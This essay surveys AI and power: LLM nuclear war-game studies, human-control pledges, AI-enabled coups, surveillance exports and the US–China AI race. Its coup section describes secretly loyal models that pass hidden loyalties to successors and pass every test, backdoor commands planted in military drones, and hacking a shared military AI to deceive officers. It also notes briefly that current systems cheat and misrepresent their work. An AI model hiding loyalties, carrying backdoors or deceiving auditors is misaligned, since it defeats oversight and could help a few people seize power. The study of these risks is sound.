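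Researchers have used war games to find out what language models recommend. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models control invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some began arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. These models are now far out of date, but later researchers built on the experiment.

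*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one.

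At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
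| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because of simulated accidents, both times after it had already chosen extreme actions. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't be certain that time pressure alone caused the change. Still, the caution GPT-5.2 seemed to show without a deadline did not carry over to the games with one.

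*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that tested single decisions instead of whole games. It gave each of eight models 9,514 prompts based on 151 scenarios written by experts, and ran each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

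The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use them. The average share of nuclear answers was 31% when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear strategies, and the researchers don't treat it as proof of bias.

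The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asked only once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite recommendation.

Neither of these 2026 studies included human players, so they can't show whether people would have been more restrained. The best comparison is a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models and national security experts played through the same simulated crisis between the US and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation. The experiment used older models and gave players no nuclear options.

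### Do the games predict real advice?

Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to single questions, but used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. Part of this gap arises because a game offers many chances to use a weapon. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions, and each decision were independent, it would use them at least once in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in how the studies were set up.

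Payne's games encouraged escalation in several ways. One of the two leaders had a risk-tolerant personality, some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again, and a model won by gaining the upper hand over its rival. Claude's explanations for its attacks sometimes referred directly to these instructions. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial. The benchmark's multiple-choice format restricted the models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to a small sample, the models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In each of those 14 answers, they proposed to cooperate on certain conditions.

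Small changes can also make models less likely to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier war game greatly reduced escalation. Jensen and colleagues cite another experiment, by Touchent, in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. These results make it hard to say that a model has a fixed tendency towards war. They are only partly reassuring, because real officials would also write prompts, and a real crisis would often have a deadline. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models.

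Another objection is that a language model has nothing to lose. Payne suggests that people may avoid nuclear war partly because it horrifies them, while a model reasons about it in the abstract. If so, a model's lack of fear is a reason to doubt the experiment, but also to worry about its advice. Human players in a war game don't face real destruction either, yet the experts in Lamparth's study were less aggressive than the models.

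Leaders also don't have to follow a model's advice, though the usual reply is that people tend to defer to machines. Shanahan calls this undue confidence in a machine's output "automation bias" and thinks advanced models make it worse. An official in a crisis would also have little time to check the answer. A president may well be more sceptical, especially about nuclear weapons, but might see only a list of options that tired staff have drawn up with the model's help. Someone who rejects the most violent of five options may still choose the second most violent. Jensen and colleagues add that software which suggests nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem more normal.

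These experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often an AI adviser would recommend force in a real crisis. But they are good evidence that officials shouldn't use a model for such advice before testing it repeatedly, under the same time pressure and with the same instructions and documents they would give it in a crisis.

### Could AI help to prevent a war?

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. Agahi thinks AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. Software trained to recognize sunlight on high clouds might have dismissed the 1983 alarm within seconds, without Petrov having to rely on his instincts.

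Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If AI reduced the time needed to assess a warning from eight minutes to two, a president would have six more minutes to telephone Moscow or wait for radar data. But the armed forces might plan to launch six minutes earlier, and faster analysis would then make war more likely. The outcome depends on the orders that governments write in advance rather than on the software.

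Better intelligence could calm a crisis by showing that a rival's troop movements are only an exercise. It could also help countries check each other's arsenals. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. AI could search thousands of satellite images for new missile silos, although the images wouldn't show how many warheads were inside. The same skill would be dangerous if it helped one state find another's missile submarines, the case that worried Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Intelligence about a rival's intentions is therefore more likely to keep the peace than intelligence about where its weapons are hidden.

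### What nuclear states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which it last reviewed in July 2026.

| Country | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | It will always keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
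| France | It will keep human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | It made the same commitment as France, and promised "human political control" of its weapons at all times |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" |
| China | People must take "the ultimate responsibility", and weapons must be under human control |
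| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | It supports human control of decisions on nuclear use and urges other nuclear states to do the same |

The American, French and British promises are broader than India's because they include the word "informing", which seems to cover the warnings and advice that reach a leader. But a promise to keep a human involved doesn't specify how much time that person must have to decide, or what information they must see. The Arms Control Association reports that the nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major ones were not discussing how to enforce the principle of human involvement. According to Perry World House, governments have not formally committed to rule out letting machines launch nuclear weapons.

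In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China have since gone slightly further. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reported agreement isn't limited to nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

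A government might also see an advantage in breaking its promise. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Payne describes earlier experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automated threats could be more credible because they left people with less control. An automated system would retaliate even in cases where a leader may lose their nerve. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed its leaders, though it reportedly kept officers in a bunker as a final check. Removing those officers might make the threat more convincing, but it would also remove anyone who could recognise a false alarm.

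Perry World House is more hopeful about an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons than about traditional arms control. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so rules that governments agree on now could remain useful for years. The most valuable rule would probably be a promise never to launch nuclear weapons on a computer's warning alone, and to require confirmation from a sensor that doesn't share the computer's software. Outsiders would find that promise hard to verify, but each country would have a reason to keep it even if its rivals did not, because it would protect the country from its own false alarms.

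## How could AI help a few people take or keep power in a country?

Nobody can rule a country alone. Other people have to fight, make arrests, run government offices and do the work that the state taxes, and any of them can refuse. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations caused a public outcry, and Nixon left office ten months later. Software that followed the president's instructions would have dismissed the prosecutor at once, with no resignations to cause an outcry.

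Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a country by replacing the people whose help they would otherwise need. They mean AI that beats the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and robots that can do everything a soldier does. But a ruler doesn't have to replace everyone, so weaker AI could pose some of the same danger.

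### Whose cooperation could AI replace?

The table shows how far AI could replace each group if it kept getting better at an ordinary pace and never began to improve itself.

| Group | How they can refuse | What AI could take over | What would still need people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Defend the parliament, or stay in barracks | Drone patrols and attacks | Holding buildings, guarding prisoners, repairing drones |
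| Police | Ignore suspects or warn them | Watching, identifying and tracking | Most arrests |
| Civil servants | Delay, leak or resign | Sorting records, drafting orders, choosing whom to inspect | Decisions that the law reserves for an official |
| Workers and taxpayers | Strike or withhold taxes | A growing share of office work | Most physical work, until robots are cheap and reliable |

A coup rarely needs a whole army, so soldiers may be easier to do without than they seem. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The rest of the army has to stand aside, perhaps because its soldiers are frightened or can't tell who is winning. Mature democracies seldom have coups because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A few hundred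 obedient drones would not change that expectation by themselves, but they would make it more dangerous for loyal soldiers to resist a coup.

### A coup that needs ten units

Suppose a coup needs all ten of its army units to comply, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten comply is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If machines that always obey replace eight of the units, only two can refuse, and the chance rises to 64%.

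In practice, whether a unit obeys depends partly on what other units do. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had tanks in the city, but units that were supposed to storm the Russian parliament refused. Other commanders saw this, and the coup collapsed within three days. Compliance can spread in the same way. Suppose the first unit still refuses with probability 0.2, but if it obeys, the others think the coup will probably succeed, and each refuses with probability 0.1.

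| Situation | Chance that every unit complies |
|---|---|
| Ten human units, independent | 11% |
| Ten human units that follow the first | 31% |
| Eight automated units, two independent human units | 64% |
| Eight automated units, two human units that follow them | 81% |
| Eight automated units whose shared software may refuse (probability 0.2), two independent human units | 51% |

Automation could therefore help a plotter by removing eight possible refusals and by making the coup look as if it is already succeeding. The second effect may be weaker than it appears from the table. A soldier who sees another battalion join a coup learns something about what other soldiers think, but one who sees robots join learns only that somebody programmed them to obey.

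In the last row, the eight machines run the same software, so they all obey or all refuse. One decision by the software's designers replaces those of eight commanders. Shared software would be very dangerous if the designers made the machines obey the president in everything, but it could also be a strong defence. If the software refused illegal orders 95% of the time, the coup would succeed only about 3% of the time.

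### Why would machines obey one person?

Armies and ministries would face pressure to make their AI obey the law and not just the leader. Davidson and colleagues give several reasons why they might still end up with AI that obeys the leader. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can reasonably ask that military systems follow orders. A war or an emergency would leave less time for debate. It is also hard to specify what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court each say the other is breaking the law. If designers leave that question open, the AI may follow whoever normally gives its orders.

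The people who would have to approve such machines have good reasons to refuse. Generals would be handing their power to the president, and legislators would be arming someone who might dismiss them. Armies are also cautious about weapons that could fail in battle. These obstacles are substantial in a democracy at peace but much weaker where a ruler has already filled the army and courts with supporters.

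Today's AI may also be unreliable in a coup. Current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, according to Chan and colleagues. A coup could fail if its drones stopped halfway to the parliament. But plotters can test software in ways they can't test people. Asking a general to join a coup is risky because the general may report the conversation. Someone with a private copy of the army's software could test an order in a thousand simulations and learn in advance whether the software would obey.

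### Could an AI be secretly loyal?

A second route is to make AI systems secretly loyal to one person, which avoids the argument over whom the machines should obey. For example, the chief executive of an AI company that has replaced most of its engineers with AI could order the AI to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive. That model could then pass the loyalty on to the successor it helps build. Eventually, an army might buy drones that run on one of these models. The drones could behave perfectly in every test and later surround the presidential palace to help the chief executive take power.

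In 2025, Davidson and colleagues described the deception that developers could train into AI at the time as basic and easy to discover. Building it into a leading model would have taken a lot of technical work, which coworkers would probably have noticed. The danger grows if AI does that work and few people watch. But an AI that can hide its loyalties from every auditor might also hide them from the person plotting to take power, and keep the power for itself.

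The full version, in which each generation of AI corrupts the next, depends on AI that does nearly all AI research. In a cruder version that doesn't need such AI, a contractor could add a hidden command that makes an army's drones land and switch off. This back door is much simpler than a loyal AI because it works without software that can understand a coup or improvise. It might still be enough for a coup to succeed, since grounding the drones for six hours could stop anyone from intervening.

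### Could a few people keep the best AI to themselves?

Davidson and colleagues expect fewer people to have access to the best AI. This matters because rivals with equally good AI could use it to expose or resist a plot to take power. The cost of developing a leading model was rising about 2.5-fold a year, which few organisations can afford for long. Governments might merge companies' AI projects for security reasons. Inside a company, managers might restrict a powerful hacking model to a handful of people, including themselves.

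Their own footnotes contain good counterevidence. In one dataset, only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by a factor of about three each year, so poorer competitors could often catch up in one or two years.

How much harm a leader could do with a lead of that size depends heavily on whether progress accelerates. Tom Davidson, one of the three, puts a 40% chance on software alone producing three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that happened, a four-month lead would be enormous. Without an intelligence explosion, the leader would be ahead by only about four months of progress at the usual pace, and opponents would have AI nearly as good. The scenario in which a company's robots secretly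 build a private army also depends on years of inventions arriving in months, so it isn't a harm of AI without a singularity.

A temporary lead could still matter in hacking, where one unknown flaw may give access to many systems at once. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which most officers in an army take advice from the same AI. A few plotters hack it and make it tell every officer at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already over. The plotters don't need robots if they can convince the officers that everyone else has given in, which is how many ordinary coups succeed.

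### Taking power by legal means

An elected leader can also take power gradually, by weakening the courts, the press and the electoral commission until nobody can stop them. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Suppose a tax office can inspect 1,000 of a country's 100,000 businesses each year. With AI, it inspects all of them and finds small errors at 30,000. The government then prosecutes only the 200 whose owners give money to the opposition. Each case is sound, so a judge who sees only one has no reason to dismiss it. The abuse is in how the government chose the cases, and someone would have to compare all 30,000 businesses to prove it.

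None of this requires AI much better than today's. Using AI this way also leaves fewer people who could object. A tax inspector who gets a list of opposition donors from a manager may recognise some of the names and tell a journalist. If a program draws up the list and drafts the charges, perhaps only three people know why those 200 businesses are on it.

### Surveillance and censorship

To keep power, a ruler mainly needs to stop opponents from organising. Secret police used to need many people for this. The Stasi in East Germany had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants, besides its informers. AI can do much of the watching. Software can match faces in camera footage of a crowd to national identity records and track who often appears near whom. Language models can pick out messages that seem to plan a protest, even if they contain none of the keywords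 on a watch list. Police can then visit a few organisers the evening before a protest, which is easier than dispersing ten thousand people.

In August 2018, a municipal police department in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang ordered a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, *AI-tocracy*, 2023).

Censorship has traditionally kept rulers uninformed too. If nobody may publish complaints, the ruler doesn't hear about corrupt mayors or unpaid factory workers until there is a riot. Some scholars think this is why the Chinese authorities have tolerated news reports of local unrest. A government could avoid this problem by using AI to read everyone's private messages. It could then learn what people are angry about while still deleting the public posts that would let them learn it from each other.

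### Does surveillance AI reduce unrest?

The best evidence comes from China. Beraja and colleagues combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. They picked out the contracts in which local police and other security agencies bought from facial recognition companies.

They first found that police buy this technology in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases of police AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Most of the increase came after the unrest.

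It is hard to measure whether the technology works because places with more unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which influences whether people go out to protest and which the police can't change. They used a statistical method to select the combinations of 18 measures that best predicted unrest, such as thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already bought more AI.

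An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

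The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, with a 95% interval running from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Prefectures also didn't get AI at random, and police who bought it may have become stricter in other ways. Beraja and colleagues don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. The study also ends before modern language models, which can search private messages as well as faces.

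Its results on staffing bear on whether rulers will need fewer people. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI replaced some of the police but created work for others, who can still refuse to do it.

Repression also helped the companies that supplied the police. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 49%. Many were for commercial customers. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

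### Who buys these systems abroad?

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country.

| Seller | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
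|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as many systems overall, so a purchase isn't evidence of repression by itself. But autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of political unrest. They didn't import more of other advanced technologies in those years, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. The purchases also coincided with a decline in democratic institutions, but that doesn't prove they caused it, because a government that is dismantling its courts may buy cameras as part of the same plan.

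These figures come mostly from company announcements and news reports, and count deals without measuring their size. More recent reports suggest that the trade continues. Collins (2026) reports in *US inherits Venezuelan surveillance built on banned Chinese tech and AI* that a Venezuelan surveillance network built on Chinese technology has outlasted a change of president, and that the new president wanted to add Chinese AI. Such a system is therefore a danger even under a government that never abuses it, because the next government will inherit the cameras and records.

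Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, sees the ability to suppress any protest as the main danger of AI in such states. The Chinese results are less extreme, since unrest continued even where the police had a lot of AI. Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, objects to treating Chinese exports as a unique threat. He describes them as part of a much wider global trade in intrusive tools, and argues that most governments want to choose from several suppliers. The deal counts support him. China's 250 deals were only about 15% of the total, so if China stopped selling, a government that wanted to watch its opponents could buy from other suppliers.

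### What if the state no longer needs workers?

People who can't vote freely may still have power because the state depends on their work. A general strike stops production and reduces tax revenue. Davidson and colleagues compare the loss of this power to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals become less accountable to citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. Revenue from AI companies could have the same effect.

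Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending and 20% from companies that run almost entirely on AI. A strike that halves the revenue from people costs the government 40% of its income, which it can't ignore for long. If the proportions were reversed, the same strike would cost it 10%. The strikers would still lose their wages, but the government could wait longer. It would also have less reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because a healthy and educated workforce would no longer bring in most of its money. This could happen without a coup, and it is one way humanity as a whole might gradually lose influence.

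The change would have to go very far first. Even the AI companies, which now leave most of their coding to AI, still employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues write that an AI's success in tests doesn't always make people more productive at work. If other organisations change as slowly as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect, workers will have time to defend their position.

Physical work is a larger obstacle. Knowledge workers make up only 20% to 30% of the world's labour force, so even AI that did every office job would not replace most workers. A rough estimate from 2025 put the cost of running a humanoid robot at $18 an hour, which could fall below $1 with mass production. But a ruler could not replace physical workers with robots until the robots matched people at all the tasks involved, such as unloading ships and repairing power lines, and that will take significant technical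 progress.

Partial automation may even give some workers more power. Even in Iran, where the state lived on its oil, strikes by oil workers in 1978 helped bring down the Shah. If a country's income came to depend on data centres, the technicians and electricians who keep them running could cut off much of that income by striking. But a few thousand people are easier to bribe or threaten than several million, and they may not share everyone else's interests.

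Economic value isn't the only source of political power. Pensioners can't strike, but politicians in democracies court them because they vote. Norway has a lot of oil and has remained a democracy. A country with secure elections could probably tax its AI companies and share the money. Losing economic power is most dangerous for citizens where elections are already weak and strikes are one of the few ways left to put pressure on the government.

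### AI that obeys the law

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup, even if the order comes from a president or the company's own chief executive. The AI would then refuse some of the orders that the people it replaces would have refused. In the Watergate case, such an AI might have replied that the president had no authority to dismiss the prosecutor.

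Laws are often unclear in the situations where a machine would have to decide whether to refuse an order. A leader could give the machines false information about an attack, or find a legal loophole that no human officer would take seriously. Armies may also reject weapons that can refuse orders. So far, the human operators of military AI have made the legal judgements, and a drone that wrongly refused a lawful order in wartime could get soldiers killed.

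Requiring AI to obey the law also doesn't protect against a ruler who writes the law. If a parliament loyal to the government legalised the surveillance of all private messages, a law-abiding AI would carry it out. The tax office in the earlier example did not even need a new law, because it broke no existing rule in any single case. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore adds a separate rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests, but somebody independent still has to decide what counts as partisan.

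A simpler measure is to keep people in the chain of command. Suppose the eight automated units can't move until three officers approve, and each officer independently has a 20% chance of refusing. Counting the two human units, five parties could then refuse, and the chance that all of them comply falls from 64% to 33%. This works only if the officers decide independently. Three generals the president appointed last month may all make the same decision, so including a judge or someone chosen by the legislature would be better.

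### Audits for hidden loyalties

In a 2025 experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the model's training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model failed. An army that tests a drone's behaviour before buying it is in roughly the same position as that team, so auditors also need access to the company's data and code.

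The experiment doesn't show that audits would catch a chief executive. That person would have years to prepare, could try to limit what the auditors saw, and might have better AI than they did. Companies can make the plot harder by dividing the training work among separate teams and having a second person check all code. They can also compute a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a number that changes if anyone alters the model, and store copies of the number with several institutions. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty that was already in the model when the fingerprint was computed.

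Buying from several companies would also help, because one plotter would then control only part of the force. But this may not protect the army if, for example, five arms manufacturers all use the same company's AI to write their software, because the army would still depend on a single source.

### Sharing access

Courts, legislators and auditors can't supervise a government whose AI they don't understand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends that many parties should keep access to the most advanced AI, both within countries and between them. Davidson and colleagues would vary the access according to the danger:

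- Planning and strategy tools should be widely available, including to all the main political parties.
- Hacking tools should go first to the people who protect important systems.
- Tools for AI research should be open to a company's employees and auditors.
- Several government bodies should oversee military AI, but few people should have it.

Wider access also creates more chances for theft and misuse, so preventing a coup can conflict with preventing terrorism. The case for sharing is strongest for ordinary tools. An opposition party with a good model could compare the 30,000 tax cases and show whom the government had chosen to prosecute, if it could also get the records. If one party controls the presidency, the legislature and the courts, sharing access among these three branches achieves very little.

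A leader on the way to absolute power could abolish any of these safeguards, but Davidson and colleagues argue that doing so would alarm other powerful people, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. That is a reasonable defence of safeguards in a working democracy, the only setting they were designed for. Where the state runs the surveillance, outsiders' main remaining tools are sanctions and export controls. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) used government and company records to trace the supply of surveillance equipment in Tibet, the Uyghur region, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and found purchasing networks designed to stay ahead of both.

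## How could AI shift power between states and companies?

A government that rents its AI from a foreign company can lose access overnight if the company or its home government stops the service. AI can therefore shift power by making some countries depend on others. It can also make a country richer or better armed than its rivals. The size of both effects depends on who has the chips, electricity, models and data, and on who can put AI to use.

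### Who has the ingredients?

The supply of chips is the most concentrated. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that run AI. TSMC in Taiwan makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found about 75% of the computing power in its sample in the United States and 15% in China. The sample covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose theirs, so the real gap may be smaller.

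China has an advantage in electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected the amount to more than double by 2030. China generates over twice as much electricity as the United States, so it could power many more chips if it could get them.

The best models are American, but their lead is small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a score an American closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months. The gap was once far wider. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives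 Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, a score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These figures may understate the lead. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Other measures show almost no lead. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on one widely used index when it came out in October. Flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi, with 58.

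Data is harder to count, but Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by letting a model make its own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. In biology, checking whether an attempt worked may require a slow and expensive experiment. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, which would favour companies that already have hundreds of millions of users.

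Countries rank very differently by AI use. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used AI in the second half of 2025. The United States ranked 24th, with 28%.

### Does the inventor or the user gain more?

In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever created AI first would rule the world (Turchin and Denkenberger, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*). A common, milder view is that the country with the leading developer collects the profits, attracts the best researchers and gets new weapons first.

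Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that national power depends on how widely a country adopts a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, and much less on who invents it or dominates the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through many American industries, which had plenty of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan made about half of the world's computer chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it never did because American businesses made more use of computers.

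To see how this could happen with AI, suppose one country has a model that makes each user 20% more productive, but only 10% of its workers use it. A rival has an older model that adds 15%, and 40% of its workers use it. The first country's output rises by about 2% and the rival's by about 6%. To match the rival without more users, the first country would need a model that made each user 60% more productive.

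Ding's evidence is a few historical cases, and historians can argue over which technologies mattered in each. His theory describes economic growth over decades and fits hacking badly, because a small team with the best model could find an unknown flaw and use it the same week, however few people in its country use AI. Without an intelligence explosion, though, no developer gets years ahead, so a country that trains its engineers and reorganises its offices has time to benefit. Ding is probably right about wealth and the military strength it pays for, but the leading developer matters more than wide adoption for espionage and sabotage.

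### Could narrow AI give one state a decisive lead?

Turchin and Denkenberger thought a state could use AI-designed weapons or an AI-assisted secret service to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning dominance over all its rivals. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin listed more routes and expected that a state would have to combine several.

| Route | What the leading state would have to do | Main obstacle |
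|---|---|---|
| New weapons | Design, test and build them before anyone copies them | Factories and tests take years |
| Disarming first strike | Find and destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once | A few survivors can destroy cities |
| Malware in nuclear command | Disable every way of giving a launch order | Nobody can rehearse on the real system |
| Code-breaking | Read a rival's secrets without the rival noticing | Knowing a plan doesn't defeat an army |
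| Geopolitics as a board game | Predict how governments will respond | The rules change and much is hidden |

Turchin says any such advantage would be temporary and might last no more than a year. That estimate is probably too high if a rival can download a model three or four months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months, which it calculates lets closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. That difference is useful to an army's programmers, but it is hard to see how it would let one state dominate the rest.

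The United States had a much larger lead from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, but it still couldn't keep the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe. Turchin's own precedent is the Allied machine that broke the German Enigma code. It gave the Allies a great advantage, but they still needed years of fighting and millions of soldiers to win.

Nuclear deterrence is the hardest obstacle. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea, and AI gives the attacker a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 60% chance of sinking all ten (0.95^10). To raise that to 95%, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% per submarine. The odds would be better if one new detection method exposed the whole fleet at once, but the attacker would be risking its own cities on software it had never used in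 a war. The rival would also respond to signs of progress by building decoys or changing its patrols.

Slow adoption uses up much of the lead. Anthropic had to go through 18 months of vetting before Claude could support classified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). A model that was 93 days ahead when such vetting began would be out of date by the end. Armies at war move faster, as Ukraine's did with drones. Hackers can use a new model almost at once, so a short lead could bring a burst of successful espionage. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala, whom Turchin cites, calls this smaller kind of lead a "major" strategic advantage and reserves "decisive" for what a superintelligence could achieve.

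A state may not know that it is ahead. In 1947, two years before its first nuclear test, the Soviet Union hinted that the nuclear secret no longer existed, and its rivals couldn't be sure what it had. Turchin therefore thinks a state would first need to spy on everyone. He proposes that a superpower seek such a lead and use it to police the world, because he sees no safe way to build a self-improving superintelligence. He calls the plan dangerous but realistic. One danger is that other nuclear powers would notice it and might prefer to fight before it was complete.

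Chan and colleagues see a similar danger in an intelligence explosion, because the prospect of one could tempt a leading state's rivals to strike first. Without an explosion, narrow AI is unlikely to give any state a decisive advantage over another nuclear power. It is more likely to do so against a country with no nuclear weapons and few computer experts, but a superpower already has little need for AI to dominate a country like that.

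### Why a fast rise can cause a war

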